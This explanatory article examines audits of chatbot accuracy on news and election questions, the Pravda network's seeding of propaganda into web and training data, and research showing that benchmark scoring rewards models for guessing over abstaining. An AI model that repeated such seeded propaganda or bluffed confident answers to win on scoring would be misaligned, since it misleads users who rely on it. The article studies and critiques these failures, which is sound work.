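*New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, counts content as misinformation if it contradicts the best available evidence. By that definition, a list of accurate facts is not misinformation, even if somebody chose every one of them to favour a tax cut. A model that persuades people using only true claims might therefore seem to pose no misinformation risk.

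Under the broader definition, false or misleading content, even accurate statements can be misinformation. Suppose a chatbot correctly reports that several people fell ill soon after a vaccination, but leaves out that just as many fell ill in an unvaccinated group. Each claim is accurate, but the reader comes away with a false belief about the vaccine, so it is reasonable to call the response misinformation. A one-sided case for a tax cut is different, because people can know all the facts and still disagree about whether the cut is a good idea. Lawyers and politicians make such cases every day, and the word would mean very little if it covered all of them.

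A workable test is to call a selection of evidence misleading if the omitted evidence would show that the reader's new belief is false. If the omitted evidence would only give the reader more to consider, the problem is one-sided influence, which can still be serious when a single company or government controls the instructions for a chatbot that millions of people use.

More accurate models would make fewer false claims in political conversations, but they would probably be no less persuasive. The British experiments found no sign that false claims persuaded better than true ones, so a model that produced 22 relevant and accurate facts in nine minutes might well be as persuasive as one that got a third of them wrong. The models in those experiments date from May 2025 or earlier, and their successors can draw on more facts.

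## Tests of chatbots on news and civic questions

Several organisations have tested how often chatbots answer questions about the news wrongly. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union study run with the BBC, 45% of answers had a significant problem. In the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. Results were better in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), a report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Models answered many of its questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods about its more sensitive topics. These results are compatible because the three organisations asked different kinds of question and counted different faults.

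### Journalists grading ordinary questions

The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran its study in May and June 2025. In 14 languages, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organisers chose the questions from real audience searches ("Who is the Pope?", "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"), without regard to difficulty. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They assessed each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant that its source lacked. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

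The 45% counts answers with any significant problem, not just false ones. Only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, which included misquotation. Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31%, and 14% of answers lacked important context. An answer with a sourcing problem could have no links, or could link to a page that did not support the claim. Readers cannot easily check such an answer, but it may still be true. If minor problems count too, the share of faulty answers rises to 81%.

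Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with between 30% and 37% for the other three assistants. The difference came from sourcing, where Gemini failed 72% of the time. All four assistants had accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant problem would have been about 34%, which is 11 points lower.

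Many of the factual errors were outdated claims. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants still named him as pope in some answers, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Results also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A test of ordinary questions like these could therefore produce a high or low rate depending on the mix.

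The test conditions differed slightly from everyday use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks. Better access should have helped the assistants, but the request to use one broadcaster's sources may have led them to cite unsuitable pages. In one answer, Gemini used a satirical Radio France segment as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute.

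Careful journalists can also disagree about whether an error is minor or misleading. Project teams checked every problem that a journalist had marked as significant, but the published method gives no figure for how often two journalists grading the same answer agreed. The graders also worked for organisations that are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their articles. After the BBC's first test, The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* suggested that later tests add independent reviewers and measure how often humans make similar mistakes. The EBU's study did neither. Without a human comparison it is hard to know how bad 20% is, though few newspapers made errors such as naming the wrong pope.

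The BBC had run that first test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. For the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but a difference that small could be due to chance, since there were only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The organisers also had to finalise the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier questions.

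The figures describe free products from the middle of 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, so they can't be taken as the error rates of current products. The test does not seem to have been repeated in 2026, although the EBU and its members were seeking ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from the German broadcaster DW.

### Starting from a falsehood

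Each NewsGuard audit tests 11 chatbots on ten claims that are spreading online and that NewsGuard already knows to be false. Each chatbot gets three prompts per claim, or 30 in total. One prompt imitates an innocent user, one asks a leading question, and one imitates a malign actor who wants propaganda. The latest public rate, the "more than 28%" above, comes from the January 2026 audit. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* for May 2026 covers the same 11 products, but its public page gives no figure.

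In August 2025, according to The Decoder, NewsGuard used a simple, innocent prompt to ask whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", a claim that came from a Russian influence operation.

Critics object that the other two styles provoke the falsehoods that NewsGuard then counts. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that all three kinds of user exist, and that it has seen propagandists use chatbots to produce falsehoods in bulk. This justifies testing all three styles but not averaging the results, which mixes accidental errors with propaganda written on request. A separate rate for each style would distinguish the two.

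Thirty prompts are also too few to rank chatbots that perform similarly. In August 2025 Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini 16.67%, which would correspond to three and five failures out of 30. The prompts cover only ten claims, so a single claim can account for three failures. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it uses its audit pages to invite readers to ask about working with the company.

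The most widely quotable finding appears in the title of NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The ten chatbots in that audit repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, as the EBU notes, the share of prompts that they did not answer fell from 31% to zero. Putting the two together gives a different picture:

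| Response to NewsGuard's prompts | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it, as a share of prompts answered | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots repeated more falsehoods, but they also gave more good answers. Among the prompts they answered, the rate of false claims rose by about a third instead of doubling. NewsGuard's multilingual audit, *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), counted both false claims and non-responses as failures. By that measure, the failure rate here fell from 49% to 35%. NewsGuard was right to be concerned, because a false answer about the news is usually worse than no answer, but "nearly doubles" leaves out the increase in good answers.

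Web search was part of the change. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that AI companies had connected their chatbots to the web and made them less likely to decline questions, which improved some answers and made others worse. A chatbot without search has no information about events after its training, so it has good reason to decline questions about them. Search can give it a reliable report from that morning, but it can also lead it to a propaganda site.

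### When hostile questions are easier

In a study of the US midterm elections, chatbots made fewer errors on questions that contained a falsehood than on neutral ones. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies disinformation. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 neutral questions that a voter might ask about matters such as registration or postal voting, and five adversarial questions built on false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines or non-citizen voters. They asked every question in English and Spanish with web search on.

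In English, 29% of the answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. On the adversarial questions, however, no model affirmed the false claim in more than two of its 50 answers (4%). Ambiguous answers were more common for some models, making up 22% of Muse Spark's answers and 18% of Gemini's.

A likely explanation is that well-known falsehoods about elections have been debunked for years, so a chatbot that searches for one will find plenty of refutations. But if a state changed its deadline for returning postal ballots last spring, old pages with the previous date may still be online. The false claims NewsGuard tests are often new and have few refutations to find, which may be one reason its rates are so much higher. The amount of reliable material on a subject may matter more than whether the question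 is hostile.

The 29% also depends on what counts as a problem. About 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and the study's summary treats only these as likely to mislead voters. Another 16% were correct but left out information that the summary describes as useful. The coding rules, however, describe this kind of omission as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. The share of answers that could harm a voter is therefore roughly one in eight by the summary's standard and more than one in four by the coding rules.

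Results varied widely between models and languages. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary questions in English, and Muse Spark to 61%. Across all six models, the share fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues warn against treating these gaps as exact. They chose states where the rules were changing or in dispute, asked each question only once, collected Muse Spark's answers by hand, and reached the other models through an API instead of the apps voters use.

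Seven analysts graded the answers to ordinary questions with help from a language model, and analysts later reviewed a sample of 300. A language model graded the answers to adversarial questions, and analysts checked 5% of them. Other testers rely almost entirely on automatic graders. For example, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* used AI judges and found at least one factual error in about 30% of answers about the news. The judges matched the consensus of Forum AI's experts 86% of the time.

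### The same question on different days

A chatbot generates its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Full Fact designed its benchmark to measure this variation. Every day for ten weeks, its staff put the same questions to leading models, five of them according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. For the first report, staff graded by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

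The chatbots were judged on five criteria. Factuality means making accurate claims and giving a fair account of the evidence. Transparency means giving sources and admitting uncertainty. Timeliness means using current information, and consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of a question. Civic responsibility includes being balanced on democratically important questions and not amplifying misinformation.

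The findings were mixed. Models sometimes presented old policies or figures as current. Several gave a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations, which could matter to someone claiming a benefit. The models did not always attribute claims clearly to sources. Clear inconsistencies were rare, but in one case a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

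A chatbot can be wrong one day and right the next. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, was an extreme example during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, found that Grok gave inconsistent answers when users asked about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. According to The New Arab's *AI chatbot Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran conflict*, Grok switched between confirming and denying that the airport was damaged, sometimes within the same minute. It also placed the imaginary airport in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran. Users probably worded their questions differently, which would explain some of the variation.

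Repeated runs can distinguish between two chatbots that have the same error rate in a normal test. Suppose each gets 10% of answers wrong, but the first fails on the same tenth of the questions every day, while the second gets any given question wrong about one day in ten. Testers who ask each question once will measure about 10% for both. Asking again won't expose the first chatbot's errors, because it repeats the same wrong answers. It will often expose the second's, but someone who asks the second chatbot the same question every day for ten days has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one wrong answer, assuming the errors are independent.

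Answers also change because the web changes. In an August analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after it published fact checks on them. Multiple models gave misinformation at both stages. Some corrected their answers within days and cited the fact check, while others stayed wrong. One fake image, which circulated after a passenger was nearly sucked out of a plane, showed a broken window in a Ryanair cabin. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* explains that the image did not match photographs of the real damage.

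An article that refutes a claim can therefore improve a chatbot's answer without any change to the model. The analysis was not a controlled experiment, and other outlets may have published corrections in the same days. Still, testers who ask about a rumour on the day it appears may find a much higher error rate than those who ask a week later, when the chatbot can look up the answer. A published rate should be reported with the date of the test as well as the version of the model.

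### The Pravda network

A dispute about Russian propaganda also concerns what chatbots can find on the web. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites publish no original material but collect it from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network has few human readers for its size, and The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

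In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, argued that the network's real audience was probably software. It used the term "LLM grooming" for filling the web with propaganda so that language models absorb it in training or find it when they search. A month later, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their answers.

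In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to an article on the University of Technology Sydney's website (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The researchers concluded that such references reflect data voids, or subjects with few reliable pages. If only propagandists have written about an obscure rumour, a chatbot that searches for it may cite them because it finds nothing else.

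The difference between 33% and 5% does not by itself show which explanation is right. NewsGuard was looking for failures. It chose stories that the network was known to have spread, and its audits include leading and malign prompts. The figure from Alyukov and colleagues is a better guide to how often a user who asks about these narratives will get disinformation, but they describe their analysis as small-scale, and 13 prompts could easily miss the subjects on which the network is most successful.

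There is now better evidence that the network's material reaches training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found content from the network in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use to train models, along with signs that models had absorbed some of it. DFRLab considers the network almost certainly intended to influence certain language models. These findings weaken the case that grooming is imaginary, but they don't show that it works, because developers filter the archive before training and the network's articles are a tiny part of it. A model may also identify a false claim as propaganda even after training on thousands of copies of it.

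The two explanations are also partly compatible. Seeding puts a bad source online, and a chatbot may then use it because a data void leaves little else to cite. Lawfare makes a similar distinction between falsehoods that spread so widely that they end up in search results and deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. An operator who wanted to influence chatbots cheaply would choose subjects that nobody else was covering. The evidence so far suggests that the Russian effort is deliberate and that its success depends mostly on a lack of better sources.

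A more direct test would be to ask the same questions with web search on and off. If a model repeated a Pravda story with search off, the story must have come from its training, and developers would need to filter their data better. If it did so only with search on, developers would need to rank sources better or have the chatbot say when it has found nothing reliable. Testers could then publish an accurate article on the subject and ask again. If the false answers stopped, the main problem had been the lack of an accurate article.

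## Why models guess, and how accuracy scores reward it

Chatbots often answer a question even when they find nothing reliable on the subject. In November 2025 researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and none replied that it didn't know. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One real organisation with those initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

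*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces such guesses to two causes. Learning to predict text leads a model to produce some false statements, even if everything in its training data is true. Later training could remove many of these errors, but the benchmarks developers use to compare models give full marks for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". The mathematics behind both claims is sound, but it is harder to establish how much of the guessing in actual products comes from benchmarks.

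### Generating statements and checking them

The theory connects writing valid statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used to make this judgment roughly, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text, and text above a chosen probability can be labeled valid. If a model's probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones well, the model will also write false ones.

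To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid statements *V* and errors *E*. The training text contains only valid statements. Their main theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

and its terms have the following meanings:

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the model's misclassification rate on the question "is it valid?". Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. The model labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|.
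- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the source of the training text.

The factor of two comes from the half-and-half test. If the model wrongly labels an error as valid, it must write that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The model can also wrongly reject valid statements because it gives them low probabilities. If such statements are common in the training text, a well-calibrated model must write about as much low-probability text itself. Very little of that text can be valid, because there are few valid statements and each of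 these has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

Suppose one person's birthday never appeared in training. Of the 365 possible statements about it, one is valid and 364 are errors. The model has no information favoring any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. Because that is just below the threshold of 1/364, the model labels every date invalid. It is right about all the errors but wrong about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is ½. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

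### Facts that appear once

A further theorem covers a whole collection of arbitrary facts. It uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from this training should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

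A model could memorise the birthdays of all the people who appeared once, so its wrong answers need not be about them. The proof relies on an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of a birdwatcher's first 1,000 sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday examples are about people who appear only once, about a fifth of further examples will be about people whose birthdays were not in the training data, and the model will get nearly all of those wrong.

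The "about" matters because the correction terms are large for small datasets. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18% for 100 million training examples but under 8% for one million. The bound is still nearly the best possible. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that memorises every fact in its training data and guesses at random otherwise, and its error rate is very close to the singleton rate. The capitals of countries all appear many times, so their singleton rate is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any errors, which fits the fact that models rarely get capitals wrong.

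The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that each can be written in only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is unrealistic, but they expect even more errors when it doesn't hold. They also assume that the training data has no errors, but real data has many, which should lead models to make more errors.

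The theorem assumes calibration, which later training can break. Pretraining, the first stage, pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict the training text better just by rescaling its probabilities. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the data does not solve the problem, since a calibrated model would learn to give that answer about as often as it appears in the data and would guess the rest of the time. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be very badly calibrated, so it does not contradict the theorem. The result therefore applies to pretrained models, before developers turn them into assistants, and OpenAI rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

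The mathematics also assumes that true and false statements have already been separated. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything that the source of the training documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if and only if it produced a statement that is not in Wikipedia. The *Nature* version starts with statements already divided into valid ones and errors, and does not specify how to divide them.

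One-off facts also don't explain every kind of error. Authors publicise their books and articles, so most references appear many times online, and the singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references, like those KPMG's readers found, are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Other errors come from the way a model represents text. For example, models miscount the letters in a word because they receive text as tokens rather than letters.

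### What right-or-wrong scoring rewards

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's answer has a probability *q* of being right, guessing scores *q* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever *q* is above zero. A model that guessed the birthdays of 3,650 strangers would, on average, score ten points and make 3,640 false statements.

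Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might get a 5 or 6. These scores influence which training data, methods and models developers choose, so a technique that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy will seem to make a model worse.

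Their main example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Its designers grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) they describe the ideal model as one that leaves a question alone when it isn't confident. Developers often quote only the share of correct answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on the questions, first without instructions about scoring and then with an instruction always to make a best guess:

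| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. The second pair of rows also shows that GPT-5-mini had good reason to abstain, since guessing raised its share of correct answers by about 6 points and its share of wrong answers by about 56.

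In an earlier comparison, OpenAI reported that GPT-5-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and left 52% unanswered. The figures for o4-mini were 24%, 75% and 1%. The pattern is the same in both runs, but GPT-5-mini's abstention rate differs by 11 points between them, perhaps because the settings were different. Errors are unlikely to be this frequent in everyday use, since the original test used questions selected because they were difficult for GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*.

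### Telling the model the penalty

The obvious remedy is to take points off for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose answer has a probability *q* of being right can expect

q − (1 − q)L

points from answering. This is above zero when q(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only when

q > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

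Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 60% chance scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. The threshold is 50% if the penalty is 1 point and 90% if it is 9.

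Penalties for errors are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Under the usual closed rubric, the model isn't told whether a wrong answer will lose no points or nine. The right penalty also depends on the use, since a wrong acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Under an open rubric, a good model should guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. Developers could add such instructions to existing benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues think this would help more than another separate hallucination test, which accuracy scores would continue to outweigh.

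The idea was tested by running Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The experiment also included a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first one, and otherwise it returns "I don't know". A made-up date is likely to change between attempts, while a well-learned one should stay the same.

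Each cell below shows the average score without the consistency check, then with it:

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
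| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the first two columns also give the error rates. For Gemini, the check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions but also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. With an open rubric, the check raised every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9.

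Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so in that case the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The no-penalty gains in the third column therefore show that a second attempt helps a little, but they don't measure the effect of abstaining.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the scoring rule. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it attempted, so all four were badly overconfident on these questions.

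### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

In the *Nature* experiment, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and warned them of penalties between 1 and 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, although at a penalty of 100 a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The questions may explain part of the difference, since a model can nearly always reason its way to some answer in mathematics, whereas SimpleQA asks for obscure facts. The models also differed, and those in the *Nature* experiment were mostly newer.

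A model can also abstain more without responding to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models with a stated threshold of 75%. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one point, when it should have raised it. The rate had little room to rise, but a higher threshold also lowered abstention without the line, by 5.5 points. Even when Moon told the models how likely their own answers were to be correct, so that they should only have had to compare two numbers, their decisions barely followed the threshold.

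These models are much smaller than the four in *Nature*, so the result may not carry over. It does show that a proper test should state several different penalties for the same questions. If a tester states only one penalty and the model abstains more often, the wording alone may have made it cautious. Varying the penalty can show whether the model responds to its size.

Changing the reward during training works much better than describing it in a prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for an error. On competition mathematics, the model trained without a penalty got 11.4% of problems wrong and hardly ever abstained. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell to 6.25%, and the model still solved 87.6% of the problems, about one point fewer than without the penalty. With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to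 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems and solved only about 63%. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything.

This is the best evidence that incentives matter, since the researchers changed the reward and the guessing changed with it. A moderate penalty nearly halved the errors with almost no downside. They also trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, which is closer to what an open rubric requires, but the model responded only weakly.

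### Ordinary users and business incentives

People who ask a chatbot about a birthday don't tell it the penalty for a wrong answer, so Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use. A model might do very well with an open rubric and then go back to guessing when the instruction is removed. But developers can evidently change a model's default behaviour, since GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions with no instruction about scoring. Testers who want to know what customers will experience should still measure that default.

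Having a chatbot decline to answer when it is unsure may also be bad for business. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing considers a chatbot that answers only when it is more than 75% confident, and argues that it would give users a worse experience. Xing thinks that users want a confident answer to any question, that working out how certain a model is takes extra computation, and that commercial incentives therefore favour guessing however benchmarks are scored.

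Xing's point about cost is fair, since the consistency check needs two answers and a comparison where an ordinary chatbot needs one answer. But the title exaggerates. SimpleQA consists of unusually hard questions, and a model that declines most of them could still answer nearly all everyday questions. The threshold can also vary, from low for pub quizzes to high for drug doses. Xing's argument is more persuasive as a warning that better benchmarks might not be enough, because a company that loses customers whenever its chatbot says "I don't know" will have a reason to train it to stop saying so.

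Like benchmarks, the reward models that score answers during later training can reward bluffing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how they can favour long, confident answers over accurate ones. Language models used as graders also tend to favour long answers and may mark a fluent fabrication as correct, which an open rubric would not prevent if the grader can't recognise the error.

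OpenAI has an interest in this debate. The paper's statement of competing interests lists three of the four people who wrote it as current or former OpenAI employees, while the fourth, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, declares none. Putting much of the blame on public benchmarks is convenient for a company that decides how to train its models and which scores to advertise. The SimpleQA comparison also favours OpenAI's newer model over its older one. None of this affects the theorem or the arithmetic of guessing, which anyone can check, and the code for the experiments is public. But it is a reason for caution about the claim that benchmarks are why hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists but do not measure how strongly it has shaped any commercial model.

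Their three categories, correct, wrong and abstain, are also crude, as they admit. A person who isn't sure can say "I think it was 1912, but check", which is often more useful than either a flat assertion or a refusal. That answer doesn't fit well into any of the three.

### Inside the decision to answer

Later work suggests that models often guess even when their internal state distinguishes questions they can answer from those they can't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, using ordinary questions mixed with unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that does not contain the answer.

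The researchers measured whether each model was about to answer just before it wrote the first word of its reply. They took the model's highest score for any token that begins an answer and subtracted its highest score for any token that begins a phrase such as "I don't know". A positive difference means that the model is about to answer. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the larger difference about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the models carried information about which questions had no answer, but they were still about to answer 27% of the unanswerable ones.

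The researchers then looked for the parts of each network that influence this choice by training adjustable gates that could switch parts off. Typically, only about 5% of the parts mattered. Those that favour answering tend to act in the earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program to decide whether to answer based on the activity of these parts, its decisions were 12 percentage points more accurate than the models' own.

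This fits the idea that models learn to answer by default and hold back only when something overrides that default, which training that rewards guesses should produce. The experiment did not test where the default comes from. It also used questions that nobody could answer from the information given. A question about a stranger's birthday is different, because an answer exists and the model may retain a trace of it from training. Still, for the models and questions tested, some wrong answers could have been avoided without teaching the model new facts.

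## The AA-Omniscience test and the choice of denominator

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. Unlike most benchmarks, it takes off points for wrong answers. The company also uses it to publish a "hallucination rate" for each model. In November 2026, the rate for OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, was 59%, even though Astra got most of the questions right. This is possible because the rate's denominator excludes every correct answer.

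### How the test works

The original version of the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An agent built on a language model wrote the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, then revised or discarded the weak ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the documentation for a version of Python was last modified, which tested knowledge of one page rather than of Python.

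Models answer from memory, without web search or documents. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and to prefer abstaining to being wrong. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades the answers. One question asks for the heat content of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The grader should mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If a model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

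Suppose a model answers *c* of *n* questions correctly and *i* incorrectly. Its three scores are:

accuracy = c / n

index = 100 × (c − i) / n

hallucination rate = i / (n − c)

The denominator of the hallucination rate, n − c, is the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the "net score", runs from −100 to 100. It is the scoring rule with a penalty of 1 that Kalai and colleagues discuss.

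Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions and no partly correct answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 570 | 300 |
| Wrong | 370 | 70 |
| Abstained | 60 | 630 |
| Accuracy | 57% | 30% |
| Index | 20 | 23 |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 37% | 7% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 39% | 19% |

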